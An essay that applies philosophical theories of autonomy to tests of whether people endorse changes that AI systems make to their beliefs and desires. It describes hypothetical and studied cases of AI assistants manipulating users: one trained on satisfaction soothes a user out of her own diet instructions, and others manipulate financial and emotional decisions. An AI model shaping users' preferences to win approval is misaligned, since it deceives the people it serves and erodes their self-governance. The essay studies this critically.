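# Theories of autonomy behind tests of whether people endorse AI influence

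## What it means to ask whether a person endorses a change made by AI

Personal autonomy is the capacity to govern oneself by beliefs, desires and values that are one's own. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what makes a desire a person's own. The argument now has a practical use, because many people hold long conversations with AI systems that can change what they believe and want. An obvious way to judge such a change is to ask the person whether she endorses it. Any procedure that does this, from a thumbs-up button to a careful interview months later, is an endorsement test. Someone has to decide when to ask her, what to tell her first and what exactly to ask about, and those decisions can reverse her answer, even though the test seems to leave the verdict to her.

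Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a woman, Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any requests she might make for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food. The assistant was trained with rewards for Alice's future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than constantly encouraging good habits. So it soothes her, and even supports her routine of unhealthy eating. Alice ends up content, but her earlier self would have been horrified and would have called it manipulation.

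Alice's contentment doesn't settle the matter, because her satisfaction was the target of the training. Training that rewards her satisfaction however it is achieved will tend to produce it, so finding her content at the end reveals little about how she got there. There are still good reasons to take her contentment seriously. It is her body and her dinner, and Carroll and colleagues stipulate that she is truly satisfied, not pretending to be. People do relax old resolutions, and an adviser who held Alice forever to what she wanted in January would be controlling her more than advising her.

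Much also depends on what the assistant told Alice, which the example leaves open. Most people would probably side with the later Alice if her worries were exaggerated and the assistant calmed her with accurate information, but not if it calmed her with falsehoods, even though she is equally content in both cases.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) measured changes of this kind in people who used an AI daily for a month. Among participants assigned to personal topics, the share who preferred an AI for sharing personal matters rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, while the share who preferred a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. Among those assigned to non-personal topics, the preference for AI barely moved (20.2% to 19.0%), so the passage of time alone probably doesn't explain the shift. Some of the people who shifted may have discovered a kind of support they value, while others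 may have lost the habit of talking to friends. The percentages don't distinguish these two groups, and asking people whether they are happy with the change might not either.

### Who judges, under what conditions, and what

Anyone who runs an endorsement test decides, explicitly or not, who judges, under what conditions, and what they judge.

These questions arose in public policy before they arose with AI. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue for "nudges", such as reminders and default rules, which steer people while leaving them free to choose otherwise. By their standard, a good nudge makes choosers better off, "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) concedes that this wording is ambiguous and gives examples that show how much the ambiguity matters.

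The first question is who judges the change. It could be the person before the influence, the person now, the person afterwards, or an idealised version of her who knows more and reasons better. In Sunstein's example, a default rule puts Mary in a cheap health plan, and she prefers it. If the default had put her in an expensive plan with wider coverage, she would have preferred that. She had no preference beforehand that could be used to judge the default, and afterwards she approves of whichever plan she was given.

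When a person's earlier and later selves both have a view, a blanket rule such as "trust the earlier one" looks hopeless in light of two cases from Carroll and colleagues. Bob does not want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories, but if it turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he would want it to keep going. Diana, tired and scrolling on her couch, does not want her AI personal trainer to nudge her, but once the nudge has got her moving, she approves of it, even for the next time she is tired. Both disapprove beforehand and approve afterward, yet most readers will side with the earlier Bob, and many with the later Diana, though not everyone will, since Diana may have had every right to be left alone. The difference between the two cases must therefore lie in something other than the approvals.

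It helps to specify which self must endorse a change, as *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) does. The paper requires that a person reflectively endorse the way her preferences have developed, judged from the standpoint of her final preferences. It also sets a separate limit on how far the system may influence her. Endorsement cannot replace this limit, because a person whom a system has thoroughly changed may well approve of the change.

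The conditions under which a person judges a change matter as much as who the judge is. Sunstein asks whether the relevant judgments are people's actual ones, which may be uninformed or biased, or the ones they would make with all the relevant information and no bias. The wording of the question matters too. Kanwal and Tran review decades of psychology on this, including the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than the equivalent death rate. So it makes a difference whether someone asks Alice about her diet just after the assistant has reassured her or just after she has seen her doctor, and neither moment is neutral.

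Whether a person endorses a change can also depend on what she is asked to judge. Alice might be asked about her new taste for guilt-free fast food, the soothing that produced it, or how her life has gone since. She could like the taste and be furious about the soothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* describes a person who endorses a desire but not the means by which others forced her to develop it. Sunstein writes that George, whom a government rule switches by default to slightly more expensive wind power, approves of both the policy and his own enrolment. Those are separate approvals, and most surveys would collect only one.

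Asking people to rate an AI adviser is also different from asking whether they endorse the changes it made. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports an experiment on financial and emotional decisions in which participants rated their AI agents on personalisation, soundness and informativeness. The ratings were similar across the experimental conditions, including the manipulative ones, so an evaluator with only those scores could not have detected the manipulation.

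Leaving the three answers unstated also makes arguments less clear. The economist Robert Sugden accuses Thaler and Sunstein of switching between two readings of their own standard. The first is that nudges help people who know they have a self-control problem, which Sugden thinks covers only a narrow range of cases. The second is that nudges serve "latent" preferences, which people would act on if they made no errors, and he considers this plainly paternalistic. Sugden (2017) argues in *Better off, as judged by themselves* that sticking to either reading would have made their book less persuasive. Sunstein disagrees and says they embraced a mild paternalism all along. The phrase "as judged by themselves" does not settle their disagreement.

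### Competence, authenticity and desires about desires

John Christman's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, substantially revised August 2025), describes an autonomous person as someone who acts on considerations and desires that are in some sense part of her authentic self and that outside forces have not simply imposed on her. Theories of autonomy usually divide this idea into two components.

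Competence covers the capacities needed to run one's own life: rational thought, self-control, and freedom from debilitating pathologies and systematic self-deception. Authenticity concerns whether the desires and values that a person acts on are her own, and theorists often explain it as the capacity to reflect on them and endorse or identify with them. A person can have either without the other. A man too drunk to follow an argument may still be acting on a desire that is his own, while a lucid and careful woman may pursue an ambition that her parents drilled into her and that she has never examined.

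Endorsement tests take their main idea from the authenticity side of autonomy. They also require competence, because approval means little from someone who cannot think clearly at the time. Alice seems competent in most respects, but it is unclear whether her new attitude to food is her own, and perhaps also whether she is deceiving herself about her health with the assistant's help.

Two further distinctions of Christman's limit the question. First, autonomy can belong to a whole person or to a person in one respect. For example, an addicted smoker may govern her life well but be unable to control her smoking. An endorsement test normally concerns one respect, so a bad result for Alice's eating would not mean that she cannot run her own affairs. Second, Christman distinguishes basic autonomy, a minimal status that most adults have, from ideal autonomy, in which a person is maximally authentic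 and free of distorting influence, and which perhaps nobody achieves. Requiring ideal autonomy would mean rejecting most of the influence that friends, teachers and novels have on people, while requiring only basic autonomy would mean accepting almost any influence on a healthy adult. A useful standard has to lie between the two, but Christman's distinction does not determine where.

All the theories distinguish between first-order and second-order desires. Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, a handout for a metaphysics course, defines a first-order desire as a desire to do a certain thing and a second-order desire as a desire to have a first-order desire. For example, wanting a cigarette is a first-order desire, and wanting not to want one is a second-order desire. Sunstein describes a smoker, Ted, who wishes he had never started and cannot quit, but finally does so after graphic pictures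 appear on the packets. Ted is glad, and his second-order desire explains why. People commonly have self-control problems like Ted's, or think they do. In what Sunstein calls a preliminary test, he asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70% agreed.

### Whether a desire is hers and whether it is good for her

"Do you endorse this change?" can mean "is this really you?" or "are you better off?", and the people who write such questions rarely say which. Hierarchical and historical accounts underlie the first meaning and explain when a desire is a person's own, while philosophers developed full-information accounts, which underlie the second, to explain what is good for a person.

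Two variations on Alice's case separate whether a desire is her own from whether it is good for her. Suppose she reads the medical evidence, thinks hard, and decides that she would rather have burgers and a shorter life. The desire seems to be her own, but it may still be bad for her. Now suppose instead that the assistant invents a frightening statistic and she lives on lentils until she is ninety. That is good for her health and probably for her life as a whole, but she chose the diet because the assistant lied to her.

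Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?*, a large study of how people use the AI assistant Claude, that patient autonomy and beneficence (acting in the patient's best interests) are both central principles of medical ethics. Doctors need both because the two can conflict. This conflict also gives autonomy its political weight. In Christman's account, being autonomous is a barrier to unchecked paternalism, while lacking autonomy, as young children do, invites others to step in. Similarly, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the early hierarchical theories of Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin as holding that a decision that accords with a person's self-consciously held values deserves protection even if everyone around her would have chosen differently.

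Sunstein is mostly interested in the other question. In his example, Gretchen likes high-calorie lunches, knows that they are high-calorie, and suffers from no bias. Her employer rearranges the cafeteria so that salad and fruit are the easiest things to reach, and she comes to like those. Judged by how she feels about her lunch, nothing has gone wrong. Sunstein admits some discomfort with planners who succeed by altering what people want, and he quotes the last lines of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which the hero has come to love Big Brother. He still holds that whether she approves afterwards matters a great deal for subjective welfare. That seems right, but her approval does very little to show that the new taste is her own.

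### Approval as the thing itself, and approval as evidence

In an election, the ballot count measures what decides the winner, while an exit poll only provides evidence about it. Both can be wrong, but in different ways. A miscount gets the deciding fact wrong, whereas even a poll conducted without mistakes may mislead if the voters who answered it differ from those who did not.

Some theories hold that a desire is a person's own because she approves of it in a certain way, so finding out whether she approves in that way measures what matters. Other theories focus on her welfare or on how she came to have the desire, and treat her approval as at most evidence. Sunstein places himself in the second group. Welfare is his "lodestar", and he considers people's own judgments a good but imperfect test of it.

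A standard way to measure the strength of evidence is with a ratio of probabilities. Let A be Mary's approving of the expensive plan after the default has put her in it, and G that plan's being the better one for her. A supports G to the extent that P(A | G) / P(A | not G) is greater than 1. In Sunstein's story Mary approves of whichever plan she gets, so both probabilities and their ratio are close to 1, and her approval is almost no evidence about which plan is better. Her disapproval would have been informative because it would have been surprising. Sunstein makes roughly this point about Gretchen. If she had disliked the salad, the nudge would have failed his standard, so the standard still rules out some nudges.

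The same arithmetic applies to an AI system that is rewarded in training for satisfying users. But it is not an objection to a theory on which approval itself is what matters, because such a theory does not use approval as a proxy for anything else. A critic of that theory has to argue that approval is the wrong thing to care about.

Practical tests measure endorsement even less directly, because they collect clicks and remarks, which are only evidence of approval. Sharma and colleagues faced this problem when they studied 1.5 million Claude conversations. They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. But the researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what someone's authentic values were, so they mostly measured a proxy, the potential for disempowerment,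 which is present, for example, when a user hands moral judgments over to the AI.

They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as regret. They found action distortion in 0.018% of conversations and distorted beliefs in 0.048%, which they regard as probable lower bounds. Some users who had sent messages drafted by the AI wrote things like "it wasn't me". Most users who had acted on false beliefs kept believing them.

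Ratings followed the same split. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment scored above average, as did those in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs. Scores were well below average only where users had acted or judged against their own values. The researchers often identified those cases by the users' regret, so the low scores partly reflect how the cases were selected. Users also rated whole conversations without an alternative reply to compare, so the data cannot show that they would have turned down a better answer. Still, someone unaware that they have adopted a false belief has no reason to press thumbs down.

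## Hierarchical accounts: the person approves of the desire that moves her

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* gives the best-known account of what makes a desire a person's own. Frankfurt thought that persons differ from other creatures in caring which of their desires move them to act, rather than in intelligence. Animals have desires too, and he allowed that some may even deliberate.

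A person's first-order desires often conflict. Frankfurt calls the one that moves her to act her will, so a craving that she resists is a desire but not her will. Among her second-order desires, he singles out the second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to be her will. He illustrates the difference with a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them, but doesn't want it to make him take the drug. Answers to a questionnaire could differ in the same way. Alice, whose AI assistant soothed away her worries about fast food, might be glad of her hearty appetite and still not want it to determine what she has for dinner.

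Frankfurt then compares three addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him, but he takes the drug anyway. Frankfurt thinks this man can truthfully say that the force that made him take it was not his own, even though the craving is in his own mind. The wanton addict may have the same two desires, and he may reason well about how to get the drug, but he has no view about which desire should win, so he isn't defeated when the craving prevails. Frankfurt counts animals and small children as wantons too. The willing addict is as addicted as the other two but is delighted with his condition, and he would try to bring the craving back if it faded.

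Frankfurt uses the willing addict to distinguish acting freely from having a free will. *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will* (Stump, 1988) lists three conditions for a free will on Frankfurt's account: the person has second-order volitions, her will does not conflict with them, and she has that will because of them. Sider states the third condition as the counterfactual that if she had wanted a different will, she would have had it. The willing addict does not meet this condition, since he would crave the drug whether or not he wanted to. Frankfurt still says that he takes it freely, because the desire that moves him is the one he wants to move him.

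Suppose Alice now says that she wants her taste for burgers to guide her. If she is sincere, she has shown that her will and her second-order volition agree, as the willing addict's do, but not that her approval keeps the desire in place. To learn that, someone would have to know whether she would still have the desire if she stopped approving of it.

### Dworkin's condition of independence

In the 1970s, Gerald Dworkin developed a similar theory, in which an autonomous person identifies with her desires, goals and values. He added the condition that no influence has made the process of identifying alien to her, and called this procedural independence. Hypnotic suggestion, subliminal influence and coercive persuasion violate it, but teaching someone to weigh evidence does not, although that may change what she approves of just as much.

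Procedural independence is an attractive condition but hard to spell out. Dworkin said that a full account would need a principle for distinguishing influences that subvert people's critical faculties from those that improve them, not just a list of influences that seem objectionable. He left most of that work undone, and anyone evaluating an AI assistant would need it. Suppose the assistant tells Alice only true things about diet, but picks the ones that will calm her. An evaluator who adopts procedural independence knows to ask whether this selection subverts or improves her critical faculties, but has no rule for answering.

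In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Dworkin dropped the requirement that people actually identify with what moves them. He redefined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires, and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences and values. He also came to think that autonomy belongs to a person's life over long stretches rather than to single acts. The change avoids an awkward implication of the identification view, that a man struggling against his drinking could become autonomous simply by dropping his objection to it. On the capacity view, it matters whether he could still raise the objection and act on it.

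The drawback of Dworkin's later theory is that it excludes very little. He accepted that even a slave could be autonomous by its definition. Under this theory, a single "yes" or "no" on an endorsement test no longer decides whether a person is autonomous. Alice could disapprove of her new eating habits and be fully autonomous, or approve of them while losing the ability to question them. An evaluator who followed the theory would want to know whether she could still question them after months with the assistant.

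### Why trust the second-order desire?

An old objection to hierarchical theories is that they lead to a regress. Frankfurt holds that a first-order desire to smoke is not automatically a person's own, and he looks to her second-order volition to settle whether it is. But that volition is just another of her desires. If it needs approval from a third-order desire to count as her own, the third needs approval from a fourth, and so on forever. If it doesn't need approval, defenders of the theory should explain why the first-order desire did. A higher-order desire also isn't obviously more a person's own than a lower-order one. A teenager's wish to be the sort of person who doesn't care about school may be a pose he picked up from his friends, while the love of chemistry he is ashamed of may be more genuine.

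Frankfurt saw in 1971 that a series of higher-order desires could go on forever, and answered that a person can end it by identifying decisively with a first-order desire. Her commitment then "resounds" through all the higher levels, meaning she has settled that no further question about it remains. This explains why a person doesn't need infinitely many desires to make one her own. Gary Watson replied in *Free Agency* (1975) that stopping this way is arbitrary. A person can refuse to go further up with any desire, and Frankfurt had not explained why the level at which she stops has special authority.

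*Identification and Wholeheartedness* (Frankfurt, 1987) argues that a person who asks herself whether she really wants to be moved by a desire can stop asking without being arbitrary. Frankfurt compares her to someone checking a sum, who has a reason to stop once she is confident of the result and expects further checks to agree. The comparison helps answer the charge of arbitrariness, but a sum has a right answer whatever the person feels, so her confidence in it can be misplaced. It is not clear, on Frankfurt's account, what her confidence about her own desire could be wrong about.

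The same essay made wholeheartedness central. Someone who fights a craving may not be divided in the way that troubles Frankfurt, because she has taken a side. She is divided when her higher-order attitudes conflict with each other. Stump borrows a case from Dostoyevsky in which a man wants to desire gambling, because it will make his friends like him, but also wants to lose that desire, because a woman he hopes to impress would admire him for that. Whether or not he gambles, he acts against one of these higher-order desires. An endorsement test that records a single answer from him will capture only the desire that was foremost when he answered.

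Frankfurt's later notion of satisfaction gives a tidier reply to the regress. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), he says that a person is satisfied with a desire when she has no tendency to change her condition, and when this comes from an understanding of how things are with her. Satisfaction is the absence of restlessness rather than a further attitude, so it needs no approval of its own and the regress stops. But people can lack the inclination to change for many reasons, and Michael Bratman pointed out that depression or exhaustion can be among them. So can soothing, which Alice's assistant had learned to do. Frankfurt's proviso about understanding is meant to exclude such cases, but his account then depends heavily on that understanding, and he says little about how much of it a person needs.

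Whittingham's *Towards a Horizontal Theory of Autonomy*, a thesis critical of all hierarchical accounts, describes how Frankfurt later came to locate the self in what a person cannot help caring about, with love as the model case. Love limits what she can bring herself to do, and she governs herself when she acts within those limits. This explains better than his early theory why some commitments feel like the core of a person. It fits AI influence less well, since an evaluator usually wants to judge tastes and opinions that are a few weeks old.

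Watson's own proposal replaces the hierarchy of desires with a distinction between a person's motivational system, the desires that in fact move her, and her valuational system, the ends and principles that she would say, in a cool and honest moment, make up a good and defensible life. A losing squash player may badly want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without placing any value on doing it, and he is unfree if that desire moves him to act. Watson adds that people seldom ask which of their desires they would like to be effective, because they usually ask which course of action is worth taking and settle which desires to act on in the process.

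This ties ownership to reasons, which a second-order wish alone need not involve. Stump makes a similar link by revising Frankfurt's account so that a person forms a second-order volition only if her intellect presents it as good, although Stump allows the reasoning to be hasty, invalid or even unconscious. According to Whittingham, Laura Ekstrom identifies the self with the beliefs and preferences that a person formed in seeking the good, and calls a preference authorised when it coheres with the rest.

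But values can be borrowed or drilled in as easily as second-order desires can, and a person can feel estranged from her own values. Someone who grew up in a strict household may still judge idleness shameful and wish she didn't. Watson later conceded a different problem, that people sometimes throw themselves into something they don't judge to be best, without feeling that their motive is alien to them. A person may think it foolish to spend her savings on a boat and still wholeheartedly choose to do it.

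Bratman appeals to self-governing policies, which are firmer than desires but don't have to be judgments of value. They are standing intentions about which desires to treat as giving reasons when one decides what to do. A woman might have a policy of giving no weight to her wish for revenge. She still has the wish, and may even think that revenge would be deserved, but she doesn't count it as a reason when she makes up her mind. Such policies also link what she decided last year to what she will do next month. Bratman thinks that this role over time, rather than their rank in a hierarchy of desires, is why they represent her own standpoint. They also cover cases where a person's values don't determine a choice, as when someone could equally well devote herself to her work or her family and settles on one.

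In *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, the philosophers Geoffrey Sayre-McCord and Michael Smith ask whether a person can have such a policy while believing that the desire gives her no real reason. If she can, they argue, it is hard to see why merely treating the desire as a reason would make it hers. If she can't, the policy comes close to being a value judgment, and Bratman's account ends up close to Watson's. His defenders could answer that people sensibly keep to policies whose merits they have stopped reviewing. Even so, his account allows for a persuasive friend or machine to give someone a new policy.

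Either theory makes a quick test harder to run, because Watson's requires evidence about what the person thinks worthwhile when she is calm, and Bratman's requires evidence about how she makes decisions over several months.

### Acknowledging a desire and approving of it

The word "identify" is ambiguous in a way that matters for writing the questions. Sayre-McCord and Smith describe an alcoholic who sincerely wants her desire to drink not to move her. On Frankfurt's account, the desire is therefore not her own. Yet it may be a central part of who she is, and she could not honestly disown it. They conclude that a person can acknowledge a desire as hers, by recognising a fact, or claim it as hers, by standing behind it because she values it. If asked "Is this really you?", the alcoholic could honestly say yes, because she acknowledges the desire. Frankfurt's theory needs a question about whether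 she claims it, such as "Do you want this to be what moves you?", to which she could honestly say no.

Sayre-McCord and Smith base their own account of the factual sense on stability. Desires differ in how strong they are at a given moment and in how likely they are to survive experience, new information and reflection. Two people may have equally strong desires to play the guitar, but one would lose interest after a dull week. Sayre-McCord and Smith call lasting desires robust and the others fragile, and hold that the robust ones are a person's own. On their account, a student who comes home from college a vegan communist, and a few months later a meat-eating libertarian, doesn't yet own either set of enthusiasms.

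An evaluator could measure robustness by checking after six months whether a change has lasted. But robustness does not imply approval, as they stress. Addiction, trauma and brainwashing all produce lasting desires. If Alice still prefers burgers next year, the preference has become characteristic of her, but she may regret it, and the assistant may have deceived her into it.

### Beliefs fit the theory badly

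Frankfurt built his theory around cravings, whereas much of what AI systems change in people is belief. Sayre-McCord and Smith try the obvious ways of extending the theory to beliefs and find them inadequate. If a belief is mine when I want to have it and want it to guide my actions, owning a belief looks like wishful thinking. If it is mine when I believe that I have it and that it guides my actions, the account leaves out the many beliefs that never lead to action and those that people don't know they hold, such as racist or sexist beliefs, which people often sincerely deny. Bratman's proposal extends more plausibly, making a belief mine if I have a policy of treating its content as a reason.

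In practice, approval is also harder to use as a test of beliefs than of desires. Someone who wants a cigarette can easily disapprove of wanting it, but someone who believes that burgers are harmless will find it hard to disapprove of that belief, because she thinks it is true. There are exceptions, as when she wishes she had never learned something or is ashamed of a prejudice she can't shake. But if she is asked whether she endorses an ordinary belief, she will consult her other beliefs and say yes. Approval therefore distinguishes the unwilling addict from the willing one quite well, but it hardly helps to tell misinformed people from well-informed ones.

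Stability does a little better, since an evaluator can show someone contrary evidence and see how she responds. Sayre-McCord and Smith imagine a mother who is as confident that her son is a responsible supermarket employee as she is that the Sydney Swans are the best team in Australian football. Match results would quickly change her mind about the Swans, but no evidence would change her mind about her son, because that belief was never based on evidence. Her belief about her son is more robust but arguably worse. They therefore add a requirement for autonomy that no hierarchical theory contains, which is that a person's values, and the beliefs and desires she acts on, must respond to the reasons available to her. She can still meet this requirement if she is mistaken because the evidence misled her. Testing for it would involve examining her reasons, which asking for her approval does not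 do.

### What a yes proves, and what people do to restrain themselves

For desires, the hierarchical account justifies a fairly simple measurement, which is to ask the person whether she now wants this desire to be the one that moves her. Researchers don't need to know what she wanted last year or how the desire arose. If she sincerely says yes, then on Frankfurt's early theory the desire is hers, and she is not in the position of the unwilling addict.

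Evaluators can go wrong by taking the answer at face value, though. The person may have had no second-order volition until someone asked, and the question may have led her to form one or merely to give a polite answer. And if the influence changed her higher-order attitudes along with the desire, she will sincerely approve. Frankfurt accepted that consequence because he didn't think the origin of a desire mattered. Evaluators who find it unacceptable disagree with his theory, so rewording the question won't resolve their objection.

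Saying that you reject a desire takes little effort, so evaluators might prefer to look at what people do to resist it. Dworkin's example is Odysseus, who has his sailors tie him to the mast so that the Sirens' song cannot lure him to his death. While he hears it, he struggles and orders them to free him. Dworkin thinks the sailors serve his autonomy by refusing, because Odysseus regards the desire to steer closer as no part of himself. Economists call such arrangements commitment devices, and a person who pays for one gives unusually good evidence of a second-order volition.

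Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, offered people a commitment device for their phones in an experiment that ran between March and July 2020. They recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phone use. Participants installed an app that logged their screen time. The analysis covers 1,933 people and focuses on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. About 60% of participants, chosen at random, could set a daily time limit for each app, which took effect the following day. Most of them could also "snooze" a limit to get more time, some only after a wait of up to 20 minutes.

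Participants who could set limits weren't paid to do so, but 89% set at least one that was strict enough to bind, judged by their earlier use. In the last three weeks of the study, after the surveys had ended, 78% still had binding limits. Access to the feature cut use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, and about 58% would give up something. The dollar figure is somewhat uncertain because the researchers carried out the choices of only 0.2% of participants.

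These people look more like Frankfurt's unwilling addict than his willing one, at least for some of their scrolling. Their limits, applied strictly to their earlier habits, would have cut use by 53 minutes a day, but use fell by only 22 minutes, mainly because people snoozed the limits. Stump objects that Frankfurt's term "second-order volition" covers both the addict who wants to stop but fails and the one who has stopped, and she reserves it for the desire that succeeds. In her terms, the limits show people's second-order desires, and the 22 minutes show roughly how effective those desires were. Some snoozes were presumably relapses, but others may have been good decisions, such as to finish talking to a friend, and the logs don't record why people snoozed.

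Economists and philosophers also mean slightly different things by a self-control problem. Allcott and colleagues define it as consuming more than one would have chosen in advance. Using this definition and a model of habit, they estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use, about 48 minutes a day. But a person can choose in advance without having a higher-order attitude. A man who limits his YouTube use may just want eight hours of sleep and have no opinion about his desire to watch, as Watson would expect.

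A participant who set no limit is even harder to interpret, because he may be happy with his use, may never have thought about it, or may overestimate his willpower. In the baseline survey, 42% said they used their phones the right amount, so contentment is probably common. But people with neither the limits nor a payment to cut down underestimated their future use by about 4%, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their past use. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) add in *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief on the same experiment, that the surveys had guided people through setting limits in line with the use they called ideal, and that simply offering the feature would probably have achieved less. That guidance may have helped some participants form the attitude that their limits then expressed.

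### What Twitter showed and what its users wanted

A ranking algorithm that learns only from clicks, replies and lingering has data about the desires that moved users to act, but not about whether users wanted to be moved by them. In Frankfurt's terms, it has data about users' wills but treats every user as a wanton, someone who doesn't care which desires move him. Asking users what they want to see provides at least some of the missing information.

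Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. Each user's browser collected the first ten tweets that the platform's engagement-based algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Users then saw all of these in random order and said, for each, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

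Users rated the algorithm's tweets only slightly higher than the recent ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, and rated its political tweets lower than the recent political ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier. Both rating differences are small, and neither suggests that people hated their feeds. But Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, and the extra time is only weak evidence that they approved of what kept them there.

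Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on approval by taking the ten tweets each person had rated highest out of about twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection. Almost all of the change came from removing tweets by the other political side and hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed at about the same level. There may have been few civil tweets from the other side to include, because each person had rated only about twenty tweets and the algorithm had picked half of them.

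A hierarchical theorist has no grounds to object to this, though it may disappoint someone who hoped that reflection would make people fairer. The theory is content-neutral, meaning that it puts no limit on what a person may autonomously want. If a partisan wants to be moved by his contempt for the other party, that contempt is his own. The survey does not quite establish that partisans want this, because wanting to see more tweets of some kind is still a first-order desire. That desire is useful because it is more considered than the one a click expresses, but nobody asked the participants whether they wanted to be people who enjoy such tweets.

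Clicks may be even worse evidence than this comparison suggests. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, a later study of the same platform, since renamed, found that the feed amplified material that conflicted with many users' values, particularly those of Democrats. One possible explanation is that people reply to posts to object to them, and the algorithm learns from the replies to show them more such posts. The researchers did not test that mechanism causally. If this explanation is right, an angry reply isn't evidence that the user wanted to see the post, let alone approved of wanting to.

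The algorithm also influences the feed of recent tweets, which is therefore not a neutral record of what people chose. Milli and colleagues note that users tend to follow accounts the algorithm has already shown them, so over the years it shapes the list of accounts they follow. A user who looks through that list today and approves of every account on it passes the hierarchical test, regardless of which ones she would have found without the algorithm.

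## Historical accounts: the person would not reject how the desire was formed

Suppose a hypnotist gives Alice both a love of fast food and a second-order volition in favor of it. On Frankfurt's early theory, the desire is hers. Many people will feel that something has gone wrong, but nothing in Alice's present state of mind shows what it is. Historical accounts therefore count the desire as her own only if she came to have it in an acceptable way.

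Several critics discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry point out that manipulation and oppression can taint a person's judgments about her desires, just as they can taint the desires themselves. Looking at her whole character doesn't obviously help. Marilyn Friedman held that a person is autonomous when her motives, intermediate standards and highest principles are integrated, with no level ranking above the others. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), Christman answers that conditioning can also produce an integrated character. A thoroughly brainwashed person will keep developing her life along the lines her brainwashers laid down unless someone interferes.

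Christman also points out that the usual idea of freedom as the absence of obstacles doesn't cover hypnosis and subliminal messages, which make a person want something without stopping her from doing what she wants. Alice's assistant likewise influenced what she wanted but never kept her from eating a salad.

Parents, schools, friends and accidents help shape everyone's values, so a historical account can't require desires to be free of outside influence. It needs a principle that separates acceptable ways of forming a desire from unacceptable ones. Dworkin wanted such a principle but didn't supply one. Christman proposed relying on the person's own response to how the desire was formed.

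### Christman's conditions of 1991

In *History and Personal Autonomy*, Mele (1993) quotes Christman's three conditions for autonomy and then criticises them. First, the person did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Second, her lack of resistance, real or hypothetical, does not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

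Christman deliberately set a low bar for rationality. He required that a person's beliefs contain no obvious contradictions and that her preferences be transitive, so that if she prefers pears to apples and apples to plums, she also prefers pears to plums. He did not require her to have good reasons by anybody else's standard, because he thought a theory with that requirement would no longer fit the decisions real people make, and so would no longer be about self-government.

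The hypothetical half of the first condition matters a lot for AI influence, because people seldom notice their own opinions forming. Ted, the smoker who quit after graphic pictures appeared on cigarette packets, presumably knew what the pictures were for and didn't mind. Alice paid no attention to what was happening to her worries, so an evaluator would have to ask whether she would have resisted if she had noticed that the assistant said something soothing every time she mentioned her health. She probably would have, at least early on, because she had told it to refuse her requests for unhealthy food. If it had calmed her with accurate information, she would have had much less reason to resist. Christman's conditions can therefore lead to different verdicts on the two cases, although Alice ends up equally content in both.

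Christman doesn't list forbidden techniques because, he says, he can imagine a person autonomously wanting to form her choices by any process a critic names as destroying autonomy. A woman who pays a hypnotist to make cigarettes disgusting to her is pursuing her own goal by unusual means. An evaluator who forbade hypnosis would have to condemn her treatment as well as the tricks of someone who hypnotises strangers.

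A manipulator can also try to control how a person responds to learning where a desire came from. Robert Young proposed in 1980 that people are autonomous if, once they become aware of how their upbringing shaped their desires, they can either identify with those desires or get free of them. Christman thought this was close to his own view but did not rule out conditioning so severe that someone would identify with a desire even after learning its origin. His second and third conditions are meant to exclude such cases. They matter for tests that tell people how an AI influenced them and then ask whether they still approve, because on Christman's view a yes proves little if the influence has also damaged the person's ability to reflect.

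### A craving with a good history

Mele's main objection is that a desire can stop being the person's own even if nothing was wrong with how it formed. *Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) retells his example of an addiction specialist who decides, after careful thought, to become addicted to heroin so that she can experience certain phenomena directly. Once addicted, she realises that the experiment is more dangerous than she had thought and judges that she should get rid of the craving at once, but she can't. She approved of every step by which the craving developed, and nothing distorted her reflection at the time. Under the 1991 conditions, she is therefore autonomous with respect to the craving and always will be.

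Mele proposed a further requirement about the present. Someone possesses a desire autonomously over a period only if, during that period, she can shed it or doesn't rationally judge that shedding it would be best. He also noticed that Christman's third condition applied only to reflection on how the desire developed, so a person could satisfy it and still be thoroughly irrational now. Christman told him in a letter that he wanted to require present rationality as well.

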